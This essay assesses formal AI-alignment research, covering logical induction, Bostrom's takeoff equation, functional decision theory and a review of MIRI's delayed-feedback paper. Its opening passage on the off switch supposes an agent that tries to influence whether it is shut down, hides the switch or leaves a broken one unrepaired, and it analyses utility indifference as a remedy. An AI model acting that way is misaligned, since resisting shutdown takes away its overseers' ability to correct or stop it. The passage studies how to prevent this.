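Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. It is easy to joke that whoever holds the off switch of a powerful AI may be in danger. It takes more work to see the open problem behind the joke, which is how to design an agent that doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed an approach called utility indifference, and a simplified version of it takes one line. Suppose the agent expects a score of a if nobody presses the switch and b if somebody does, and the chance of a press is p. The designers add a bonus of a − b whenever somebody presses it. The agent's expected score is then

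(1 − p)a + p(b + a − b) = a

Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by hiding the switch or by pressing it to collect the bonus. It also gains nothing by repairing a broken switch, so it won't repair one. Checking this takes only school algebra, but the argument turns a joke into a requirement and exposes a gap in one obvious way of meeting it. Yudkowsky reports that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" but still counts it as a lot of progress, because a student who knows the idea and its failure starts further along.

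### Models that nobody can run

Soares defended models that are simple in a different way, because they ignore the cost of computing. MIRI's researchers would imagine designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and look for the steps they still could not carry out. Faster chips won't remove an obstacle of that kind. When a reviewer complained that one of the algorithms took exponential time, Soares replied that earlier ideal reasoners could not be computed at all, so even a "doubly exponential" algorithm was progress. (If an algorithm needs 2^(2^n) steps, a problem of size 10 takes about 10^308 of them, so this is progress of a very theoretical kind.)

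Other reviewers objected that real systems will rely on rules of thumb and not on logic. Soares answered that rules of thumb approximate something, and probably won't work very well if the thing they approximate doesn't. This is less convincing than it sounds, because gamblers managed for millennia without probability theory, and central bankers for centuries without macroeconomics. But both groups could survive their losses and learn from them, and defenders of theory doubt that the builders of very powerful AI will be able to.

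Soares also attributed odd notation to MIRI's deliberate choice of questions that suited no established field, in the hope of finding "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Specialists in the nearest field find the result clumsy because it uses their tools for a purpose they don't share. He admitted that the notation in one paper was more unusual than it needed to be.

### Why the core should be mathematical

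One argument for formalising a simple idea, even one that could presumably be explained in three paragraphs of English, is that informal reasoning nearly always depends on some intuition that the reasoner can't put into words. Writing a mathematical definition makes him state it, so that other people can build on the result without guessing what he meant, and he may notice his own bias. Mathematics also favours explanations whose simplicity doesn't depend on human concerns. People explained nature in terms of human-like motives for thousands of years and may be tempted to do the same with AI. Precise numbers matter less in alignment, since researchers will seldom know the parameters of a model to better than an order of magnitude.

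People can make sandwiches well without theory because the problem is familiar, success depends on human taste, and a failed attempt only wastes some bread. AI risk is unfamiliar, it concerns systems that need not resemble people, and a mistake might be catastrophic. Theory helps here because it lets people draw conclusions from less data. But deep learning is also unfamiliar and not especially human, and it advanced mainly through trial and error, with modest help from theory. The argument for theory in AI risk therefore depends mostly on how much harm mistakes could do.

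Defenders of theorems add that a theorem, unlike a test result, still applies after a system becomes more capable or builds a successor, provided that its conditions still hold. Critics reply that they may not. For example, a proof might treat training as a smooth process that follows a differential equation, but real training moves in finite steps. At a saddle point, it may go down a different side from the one the equation predicts and produce a system that the proof doesn't cover. Defenders answer that the theorist then chose bad conditions. They would start from weak conditions, test them by experiment and build up from there. They also point out that theorems about idealised computers apply quite well to real ones.

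Others say that anyone who thinks there will be only one attempt should work on ways to get more. At least some defenders concede most of this. If developers can test a series of gradually stronger systems and fix each one before the next arrives, theorems matter less.

One commenter in these exchanges said that finding the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. He raised this as a difficulty for the project, but it supports Yudkowsky's view of simple results. If most of the work goes into deciding what to prove, the proof may well be easy.

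### What would count against this view

On this view, a reader who finds a lemma trivial or a notation strange has no evidence that the work is empty, and little evidence that it is good. Suppose one formal paper in twenty contains a valuable idea, and that 90% of the valuable papers look slight, compared with 60% of the rest. A paper that looks slight then has about a 7% chance of being valuable, up from 5%. These figures are invented, but looking slight is weak evidence as long as most papers of both kinds look slight.

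Reviewers also can't easily refute the view that good formal work often looks slight, because it predicts that they will be unimpressed. Soares said in advance that he expected mostly lukewarm reviews, so lukewarm reviews could hardly change his mind. He did say that serious technical flaws would surprise him. One reviewer then reported gaps in a proof in the paper, and one of its authors published clarifications. Correctness is a low bar in any case, since a spurious theorem can have a valid proof.

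If an idea is valuable and looks obvious only in hindsight, people who wanted it earlier should have tried and failed to find it. It should also rule out some possibilities that nobody had known how to rule out, and other researchers should eventually find a use for it. These criteria would be a better test of an idea than how impressed people are by it.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best candidate is a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe such uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. For example, a sensible person without a computer would give a 10% probability to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. But if the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as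 anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure about the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of mathematics has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Every day the reasoner posts its prices, and a slow process of deduction adds to the list of proved theorems. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. They may use any strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

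A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues measure gains and losses by valuing a trader's shares in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so the reasoner fails the criterion. A trader can also profit from prices that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof will ever settle which. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every world not yet ruled out.

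The same reasoning gives a sensible probability for the digits of π. If the reasoner priced "the nth digit is a 7" at 5 cents for every large n, about a tenth of the shares would eventually pay $1, and a trader who bought them all would average 5 cents of profit on each. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, in which case some trader could use it and the prices would have to reflect those predictions.

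Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets the criterion a logical inductor. It also learns patterns before anyone can prove them. For example, a program might take longer and longer to run as its input grows but always output 0, 1 or 2, with no general proof that it does. The logical inductor learns to expect one of these outputs for input n by day n, however long the program would take to finish.

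A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents seems to break the scheme. At any lower price it is worth a dollar and traders will buy, while at 50 cents or more it is worthless and they will sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously as prices change, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm pools more and more traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain.

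### How the criterion fares

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that philosophers, logicians and computer scientists had wanted from such a reasoner, some of which go back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They designed their algorithm to have two of them: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. They then proved that ten more follow. The algorithm lacks three others. It isn't efficient, it doesn't decide what is worth thinking about, and it never becomes certain of some general laws however many instances it sees. (No computable method can have this last property and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.) It is unclear whether the algorithm has the other two. The criterion misses some of the targets other people set, so it is at least not empty notation.

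McDermott's renaming test gives a more mixed result. If "probability" were renamed G0034, the logical induction criterion would still tell a reader which sequences of G0034s are allowed. Renaming "self-trust" would lose more. In the paper, the term names a theorem that relates today's prices to later ones, but someone who hears that a logical inductor trusts itself may imagine much more than that.

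Yudkowsky's own test is harder to apply. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states the criterion roughly in one sentence, so its core is simple. But the full paper runs to more than 120 pages, mostly proofs, which might suggest flailing. Yudkowsky allows for this, contrasting the simple concept of a causal model with the difficulty of everything Judea Pearl went on to prove about it. But if a short core and a long appendix can both be good signs, his test will seldom count against anyone. The decades of earlier attempts are better evidence that the idea was hard to find.

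The history of logical induction also supports the defenders' case. Earlier in 2016, MIRI had released a paper on respecting logical relations before they are proved, so that two mutually exclusive claims get probabilities that add up to at most 1. A companion paper covered learning from frequencies, so that a reasoner who has seen enough digits of π considers 3 and 5 equally likely for a distant digit. A reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by the work on logical relations, and Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. But MIRI was surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two tasks seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, where both abilities follow from one criterion.

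A reader could have dismissed either paper for good reasons and missed what came next. But this is one success, chosen in hindsight by people who were pleased with it. To judge how much patience slight papers deserve, someone would also have to count the ones that led nowhere, and nobody seems to have done so.

### What followed and what is missing

Other researchers have found some use for the theory. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and adopts its method of pricing sentences that no proof can settle. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) addresses how a reasoner with limited computing power should make decisions, which logical induction left open. Its agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the high rewards they predict. When two such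 agents play a game against each other, they can settle on any joint strategy that gives each at least what it could secure alone. The result is general but doesn't determine which strategy they will settle on.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits logical inductors with not treating the output of an unfinished calculation as a coin toss. It also notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computing a task requires. An engineer therefore can't use the theory to work out what a particular system will know after a month.

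A deeper limitation than the missing estimates is that you can't tell from a record of a system's prices alone, however long, whether the system is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could price every sentence at zero for a million days and still satisfy the criterion. Romer's complaint about Lucas and Moll also concerned a claim about a limit that no observation could refute. But Lucas and Moll called their two models observationally equivalent, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm in the introduction as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". That description matches their mathematics, so logical induction is not mathiness under Romer's amended definition.

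Good formal work may still be the wrong thing to work on. One of the 2016 reviewers cared less about what a system does in the limit than about whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now. The reviewer's example of good research was a correction to Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning method. The correction fixed the method's known tendency to overestimate how well things will go, and it improved performance. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do such work without MIRI's help. He also thought it would be very hard to make advanced systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, a claim the reviewer could have disputed while accepting every theorem.

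Logical induction is also an unusually favourable case for the defenders. Uncertainty about the digits of π was already a mathematical subject, so the theory needs hardly any interpretation. The forum commenter who found mathematical gloss confusing was talking about psychological and machine-learning concepts. Formalising "goal" or "agency" takes a great deal of interpretation, so success with π is weak evidence that the same approach will work for them.

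Many critics now object mainly to how long formal work would take. One complained that the mathematicians want a hundred years and nobody will give them that long. Yudkowsky himself has since said that too little time remains for agent foundations to have much effect. Defenders reply that nobody knows how much time is left, and that methods good enough for roughly human-level systems may fail on much stronger ones. They add that mathematicians are cheap to fund, that many would not otherwise be training models, and that theorists described some of the problems studied in today's safety experiments years before anyone could run those experiments.

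Logical induction specifies how prices should behave in the long run, but someone would still have to find those prices inside a neural network. It therefore does not yet supply the measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" that Levine called for in 2026.

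## Notation that rules nothing out

Notation is empty when it rules out no possible case, so that nothing could show a statement written in it to be wrong. The formula x = x is empty in this sense, and some formulas in published work are closer to it than they look. By contrast, the logical induction criterion rules out some reasoners, such as one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. An author can easily miss that a formula is empty, because it will agree with every example he tries.

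The quickest way to test a formula is to name a case it rules out. Under Solow's equation for capital, for example, a country that saves nothing can't end the year with more machines than it started with. If even the author can't name such a case, there probably isn't one. It also helps to write down what type of thing each symbol stands for, what values it can take and in what unit. The term "location" in growth theory failed this second check.

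Another test is to look for a degenerate model, a trivial object that satisfies every definition. Suppose a paper claims that intelligent systems maximise some function u, which scores everything a system might do. Let u be 1 for whatever the system actually does and 0 for everything else. The claim is then true of both a chess program and a brick, since the brick scores 1 for lying still. To separate the two, the author has to say which functions count. A reader can also replace the names with letters, as McDermott did, and check which conclusions still follow.

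### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks how fast a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He models the process with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows is given by dI/dt = O/R, where O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains optimization power as the effort applied to the problem, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter through that effort. The speed of takeoff matters because it determines what people could do in response. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

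In their criticism of this equation, Lipton and Steinhardt called "intelligence" and "optimization power" suitcase words, Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together. But suppose we grant that each term is a single number. If intelligence rises by 10 points a year, the equation fits with an optimization power of 100 and a recalcitrance of 10. It fits equally well with 20 and 2, or with 5 and 0.5. Whatever the growth rate, and whatever anyone believes about the effort, some value of R makes the equation true. (If O and R must both be positive, the equation does forbid intelligence from falling, but nobody was arguing about that.)

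Ohm's law has the same form, with current equal to voltage divided by resistance. If we define resistance as voltage divided by current, the equation cannot fail. Ohm discovered that the resistance of a metal wire at a steady temperature stays the same when the voltage changes. If 10 volts drive 2 amps through a wire, its resistance is 5 ohms, so 20 volts should drive 4 amps. An incandescent light bulb breaks this rule because its filament heats up and its resistance rises. Physicists can detect the exception because they measure voltage and current separately and use the equation to define only resistance. Bostrom's equation also has three quantities, but he gave no way to measure any of them.

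Researchers could make recalcitrance measurable by agreeing to measure intelligence in points on a fixed set of problems and effort in hours of skilled work per year. Recalcitrance would then be the number of hours it takes to gain a point, and they could check whether a point takes more hours this year than last.

Anyone who claims that "intelligence will grow exponentially" has to choose a scale for intelligence. Suppose a system's score goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years. A colleague who counts doublings instead would record 0, 1, 2, 3. Growth is exponential on the first scale and linear on the second. We have a reason to prefer the usual scale for mass, because two one-kilogram weights balance a two-kilogram weight. It's much less clear what it would mean to add two intelligences, so the claim has no definite content until someone says which scale they are using and why.

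### What the extra assumptions add

The equation becomes a theory once someone adds assumptions about O and R. Suppose recalcitrance is a constant k, and the system does all the work of improving itself, so that its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence: O = cI. Then

dI/dt = (c/k) I

and the solution is I(t) = I(0) e^(ct/k). Intelligence doubles when e^(ct/k) = 2, which happens after a time of k ln 2 / c. If k is 3 and c is 1, with time in years, the system doubles about every 2.1 years.

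This would be false if a system took two years to double and then four years to double again, and at least one of the assumptions would then have to be wrong. But the growth curve determines only the ratio c/k, so without a separate measure of effort nobody could tell k = 3 and c = 1 from k = 30 and c = 10.

Other assumptions about recalcitrance give very different futures. The table keeps optimization power equal to I and starts the system at I = 1.

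| Assumed recalcitrance | Intelligence at time t | Intelligence at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/I | 1/(1 − t) | already infinite at t = 1 |
| 1 | e^t | about 22,000 |
| I | 1 + t | 11 |
| I² | √(1 + 2t) | about 4.6 |

All four rows satisfy Bostrom's equation. People who disagree about takeoff speeds are disagreeing about what belongs in the left-hand column, which the equation does not determine.

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a slightly richer version against Bostrom, in which optimization power is αI + β, where β is the contribution of outsiders such as a team of researchers. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence again grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles at a constant rate and there is no explosion. Benthall wrongly adds that growth always approaches this rate from below. It can approach from above if outsiders contribute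 enough at the start. The error is harmless, and readers can catch it because Benthall stated his assumptions.

Benthall then argued that recalcitrance is high, at least for prediction. A system that predicts by Bayes' rule can improve its accuracy, its speed, its data or its prior (the beliefs it starts from). Its accuracy can't exceed that of a perfect calculation and its speed can't exceed what its hardware allows, so at those limits its recalcitrance is infinite. This shows that a ceiling exists but not how high it is, and a system might improve enormously before reaching it. Benthall also counts the prior as impossible to improve, because a Bayesian agent's prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data. On that definition, a machine that finds better starting beliefs by experiment has merely used data well, so the argument shows little about what machines can do. Benthall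 didn't consider his case decisive, but it can at least be disputed.

He also called Bostrom's model useful for explaining intuitions despite its lack of units, which is a fair defence. A country's population changes by births minus deaths plus net migration. No census could refute this, but it is useful because people who use it know to look for all three figures. Bostrom's equation similarly separates the effort people and machines make from the difficulty of the problem. It reminds the reader that an improving system may add to the effort, and that the work may also get harder.

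The population formula has the advantage that officials can count births, deaths and migrants separately. But even a bare checklist is useful if readers know that it is one. The equation is misleading only when someone cites it as a reason to expect a fast takeoff, because it is equally compatible with a slow one. According to Benthall, Bostrom argues separately that the physical properties of computers will make recalcitrance lower for machines than for humans. The forecast has to rest on that argument, which would be just as strong without the equation.

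### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a harder case, because most of its formula is well defined. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes it for situations in which others can predict what an agent will do. One of the paper's main examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and she left before the agent chose.

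In causal decision theory, one of the two standard views, the agent compares what each act would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. An agent who reasons this way takes both and usually finds the closed box empty.

An FDT agent treats its way of deciding as a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function gave each possible output. The predictor had an accurate model of the function, so if the output were different, her prediction would usually be different too. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000.

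In slightly simplified notation, FDT chooses the act a that maximises

E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function F given its observations x. The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and uses a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

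The difficulty is that F(x) is a mathematical fact. If the function outputs "one box", it could not have output "both", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything other than 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" a counterpossible, and they have no agreed general account of which ones are true. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would let an agent suppose any mathematical statement to be true, but admitted that it wasn't clear how to define one. Instead, they made the graph, including its arrows for mathematical dependence, an input to the formula.

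Once a graph is given, the formula passes the tests. Each symbol has a type, and if the graph has an arrow from F(x) to the prediction, the formula rules out taking both boxes. But FDT has no general procedure for deciding which arrows to draw, and if the graph can be chosen freely, FDT allows either answer to one of its own main examples. Without the arrow from F(x) to the prediction, an agent that follows the formula takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

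Causal decision theory needs a graph as well, but researchers have ways to discover causal arrows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how one could do it in principle: find agents similar to yourself who face the same choice, assign their acts at random in a way the predictor could not foresee, and record how they fare. Nobody can run such an experiment on a function, because nobody can assign it an output that it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this difference, writing that Pearl had explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, that nobody had yet done the same for other kinds of dependence, and that this was "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

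MacDermott and colleagues also show that the choice of graph can change which action comes out better. Suppose two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. The better action depends on what it means for one copy's policy to be different. If it means a change in how the code compiles on that copy's machine, the other copy stays the same and defecting gains $1,000. If it means a change in how the code compiles everywhere, both copies change together and cooperating is better by $999,000. FDT uses the second interpretation, which seems reasonable for exact copies, but it's harder to know how to treat a twin whose program is only similar.

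### What the critics objected to

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his complaints was that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". Mathematicians suppose something impossible in a proof by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows from it, including nonsense. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, which it doesn't, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

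Schwarz added that the agent's probabilities may stop making sense. When the agent supposes that its function gives an output other than the actual one, it presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the function does not give that output, so the agent is certain of both the supposition and the facts that rule it out. He also asked what else the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT gives one output for Newcomb's problem and another for some unrelated problem. If changing the first also changes the second, an agent might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of a different act in the unrelated problem.

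William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, developed the point with less capable predictors. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. Her predictions may still be better than chance, though she isn't running the agent's decision function or anything like it. MacAskill argued that without an account of the counterfactual, there is no way to tell whether her prediction depends on the function's output, which makes FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

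He also doubted that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. It might compute the negative of each sum, or the minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case it computes exactly what ours does. The wiring is the same either way. If he is right, whether the predictor ran the agent's function depends on how someone chooses to read the predictor's symbols, so an FDT graph lacks an interpretation as well as a rule for drawing its arrows.

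MacAskill and Schwarz also reject some of FDT's advice. In one of MacAskill's cases, an agent must either take a box with a bomb in it or pay $100 for an empty one. A predictor who is almost never wrong has simulated the agent and left a note saying that she expected it to pay, so she put the bomb in the other box. An FDT agent takes the box with the bomb, because if its function had that output, the simulation would almost certainly have had it too, and there would have been no bomb. This objection is in tension with the charge that FDT is empty, since a theory that rules nothing out can't give terrible advice. Both criticisms can be right only if FDT gives clear answers in some cases and none in others. That seems about right, since nearly everyone draws the same arrow when the predictor runs an exact simulation, but nobody knows what to draw when she bases her prediction on nationality.

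### Attempts to supply the counterfactual

Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They can do this because nobody knows which. An agent that is still deliberating is in a similar position, since it doesn't yet know its own output. The forum post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes what goes wrong if it finds out too early. Suppose an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill proves in advance that it will take the $1. In ordinary logic anything follows from a false "if", so it can also prove that taking the $100 leads to something terrible. It therefore takes the $1, and its first proof turns out to be correct.

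Soares and Fallenstein had tried both graphs and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* suggests that the agent should imagine having different source code, so that it never has to suppose anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea and found that it raised the same question again. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicted its real function had predicted the new one instead, which still requires specifying who those predictors are.

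Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents don't need counterpossibles. If "my decision function" means whichever function I happen to use, then "if my decision function had output both boxes" is an ordinary supposition, because I might have used a different function. Few people know which function they use, so this reading suits them, but it doesn't suit an AI system that has read its own source code and is certain that it would use the same function whatever the output. The problem therefore remains for such systems, and artificial agents were the original reason for developing FDT.

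For such agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's own terms mean. The theorist's "not" and "and" keep their usual meanings, so the probabilities can still obey the usual laws. This answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. But an agent could reinterpret its terms in countless ways, and Kocurek grants that he has no complete theory of which reinterpretations are reasonable.

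*Operationalizing FDT*, another forum post, proposes a way to discover the arrows in a causal graph. Such a graph implies that certain variables stop being informative about each other once a third is known. The post looks for the same patterns in an agent's uncertain beliefs about mathematics. This works only for facts the agent doesn't already know, so the method needs a way to make the agent forget. One option is to give the agent a logical inductor and return to the prices of an earlier day, which would be a real use for that theory. The final recipe still contains a step that relies on intuition, and the author says a proper formalisation would have to remove that step.

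### Open and settled placeholders

A placeholder is a symbol that stands for a definition nobody has supplied yet. New theories often need placeholders, and a theorist can prove useful results that depend on one. "Given this graph, an FDT agent takes one box" is a sound result even if nobody knows how to find the graph in general. "FDT agents do better than causal ones" is a much larger claim, because it also depends on cases where nobody knows how to draw the graph. If the author marks the placeholder as open, readers can accept the conditional result and withhold judgment on the larger claim until someone supplies the definition.

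*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) acknowledges in its abstract that a full specification of functional decision theory (FDT) will require a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, but says that the classic problems don't need one. This is a reasonable defence for problems that involve exact copies or good simulations.

Yudkowsky and Soares are just as frank in the body of their paper, where they call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the "main drawback" of FDT relative to causal decision theory. But they don't mention this drawback in the abstract, where they say that they define FDT, and in the overview they credit the theory with "practical feasibility" and a new account of counterfactual reasoning. Someone who read only those pages would think the counterfactual was settled. An engineer who then tried to build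 an FDT agent would have to draw the graph that the formula requires.

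## Old ideas under new names

A formula that rules out many cases still adds nothing if an older formula already ruled out the same ones. It is then a notational variant, meaning a known idea in new symbols or names, from which nothing new can be proved. Critics often make this charge because two theories look alike, but resemblance isn't enough to prove it. A critic has to find an older term for each new one, translate the definitions and theorems, and list whatever has no translation.

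Suppose a paper defines an agent's "doubt" about a claim as D = −log p, where p is the probability the agent gives it, and proves that doubts about independent claims add up:

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B)

If we replace each D with −log p, the theorem becomes p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B), a standard textbook result. Any other theorem about D translates in the same way, since each value of D matches exactly one value of p. D therefore gives us no new results, although it may still be convenient because adding is easier than multiplying.

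Even a complete term-by-term translation between the old and new versions doesn't show how the new one came about. The authors may have relabelled something they had read, or worked it out without knowing that anyone had done it before. Working it out independently is more to their credit, and it suggests that the idea is a natural one to reach. Some restatements do add something, because the new form lets people prove things that nobody had managed to prove in the old one.

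### A dictionary for delayed feedback

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies how to predict the results of computations too large to run. Its work on learning from frequencies later fed into logical induction. One of its examples is predicting whether the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. A learner can practise on small values of n, but each answer takes much longer to compute than the last, so the wait between a prediction and its answer grows without limit.

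They treated this as a problem in online learning, where a learner predicts one outcome after another with advice from a set of forecasters. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the forecaster that did best. The learner is consistent if its expected regret per prediction shrinks to zero.

One of the experts in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) objected that a framework for delayed feedback already existed, and that the paper had reintroduced it "with unclear notation and definitions". The reviewer pointed to work such as that of Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. Most of the dictionary is easy to write:

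| MIRI's paper (2016) | Older framework (2013) |
|---|---|
| Observation: a set of pairs (index, outcome) | Feedback set: a set of pairs (time, feedback) |
| Loss | Reward, with the sign reversed |
| Consistent: expected regret divided by n tends to 0 | Consistent: the same |
| Independent subsequence | The predictions made by one copy of the base algorithm |
| Forecasters that may abstain | No counterpart |
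| Matching a Bayes-optimal forecaster on each prediction | No counterpart |

The fourth row is the least obvious. Joulani and colleagues run many copies of an ordinary learner. While one copy waits for an answer, their algorithm gives the next prediction to a copy that isn't waiting, or creates a new one if they all are. Each copy therefore gets the answer to one prediction before it makes the next, as if there were no delay. Garrabrant and colleagues call any list of predictions with this property an "independent subsequence".

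The reviewer also noticed that the older theorem doesn't require bounded delays, although the introduction to MIRI's paper says that it does. If the ordinary learner has a regret of at most f(n) after n predictions, the version for delayed feedback has an expected regret of at most

(G + 1) · f(n/(G + 1))

where G is the expected value of the largest number of predictions that were ever waiting for answers at once. If f(n) = √n, this comes to √(n(G + 1)). Suppose about 1,000 predictions are waiting after a million, and about 10,000 after a hundred million. The bound is then about 0.03 per prediction in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so average regret can vanish even though the backlog grows forever.

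But if nine-tenths of all predictions are always waiting, the bound stays at about 0.95 per prediction, which is almost no guarantee when losses lie between 0 and 1. MIRI's paper is about cases like this.

### One toss counted a hundred times

The reviewer also asked why the paper had ignored the simplest method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster. Soares replied that this forecaster fails in P#, an environment the paper describes in its third section.

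P# is a sequence of results from fair coins. The first coin's result appears once, the second's ten times in a row, the third's a hundred times, and so on. The learner has to make all its predictions about a coin before it sees the result, so the best prediction is always 50%. One forecaster always predicts 50%. Of two others, which Garrabrant and colleagues call gamblers, one is always certain of heads and the other is always certain of tails.

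The loss is the squared error. A prediction of 50% therefore costs 0.25 every time, while a gambler loses nothing when right and 1 when wrong. If the first four coins land tails, tails, heads and tails, the total losses are as follows:

| Forecaster | After coin 1 | After coin 2 | After coin 3 | After coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 2.75 | 27.75 | 277.75 |
| Always heads | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1,011 |
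| Always tails | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The gambler who was right about the latest coin is always in the lead, because the latest run makes up about nine-tenths of all the predictions so far.

The exponentially weighted average forecaster averages the forecasters' predictions, giving each a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is that forecaster's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. After the third coin, the heads gambler has lost 16.75 less than the 50% forecaster, so with η = 0.5 it has about 4,300 times the weight. The method now assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the fourth coin landing heads, although it has no information about that coin. Its expected loss over the next thousand predictions is about 500, against 250 for the 50% forecaster.

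These weights would make sense if the third coin's hundred appearances were separate tosses, because a hundred heads in a row are very strong evidence against a fair coin. But there was only one toss, and the method counts it a hundred times. If the method counted it once, the heads gambler would gain on the 50% forecaster by a factor of only e^0.125, or about 1.13. Long delays alone wouldn't cause this error, since with a new toss each time, even a few answers would eventually show that the gamblers are poor forecasters.

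An obvious fix is to give later predictions less weight. If prediction n counts for 1/n, a run from prediction N to prediction 10N has a total weight of about ln 10, or 2.3, wherever it starts, so each coin counts about equally and the gamblers lose their advantage. Garrabrant and colleagues respond with a second environment in which the kth coin's result appears 10^(10^k) times. Each run there has about ten times the total weight of the one before, so the gamblers regain their advantage.

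The paper's own algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on an independent subsequence, which in P# means one prediction per coin. After 20 coins, the 50% forecaster has a total loss of 5 and each gambler has a total loss of about 10. The paper proves that EvOp's predictions converge to those of a Bayes-optimal forecaster (one whose predictions are the best possible given the available information) if the set of forecasters includes one. But getting through 20 coins takes about 10^19 predictions, and the paper says that calling its bounds on convergence speed weak "is an understatement".

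Soares was therefore right about the standard method. The paper had already warned that any learner that weights forecasters by their regret will have trouble in P#. But that passage doesn't use the method's usual name, which may be why a specialist in delayed feedback thought the paper had overlooked it.

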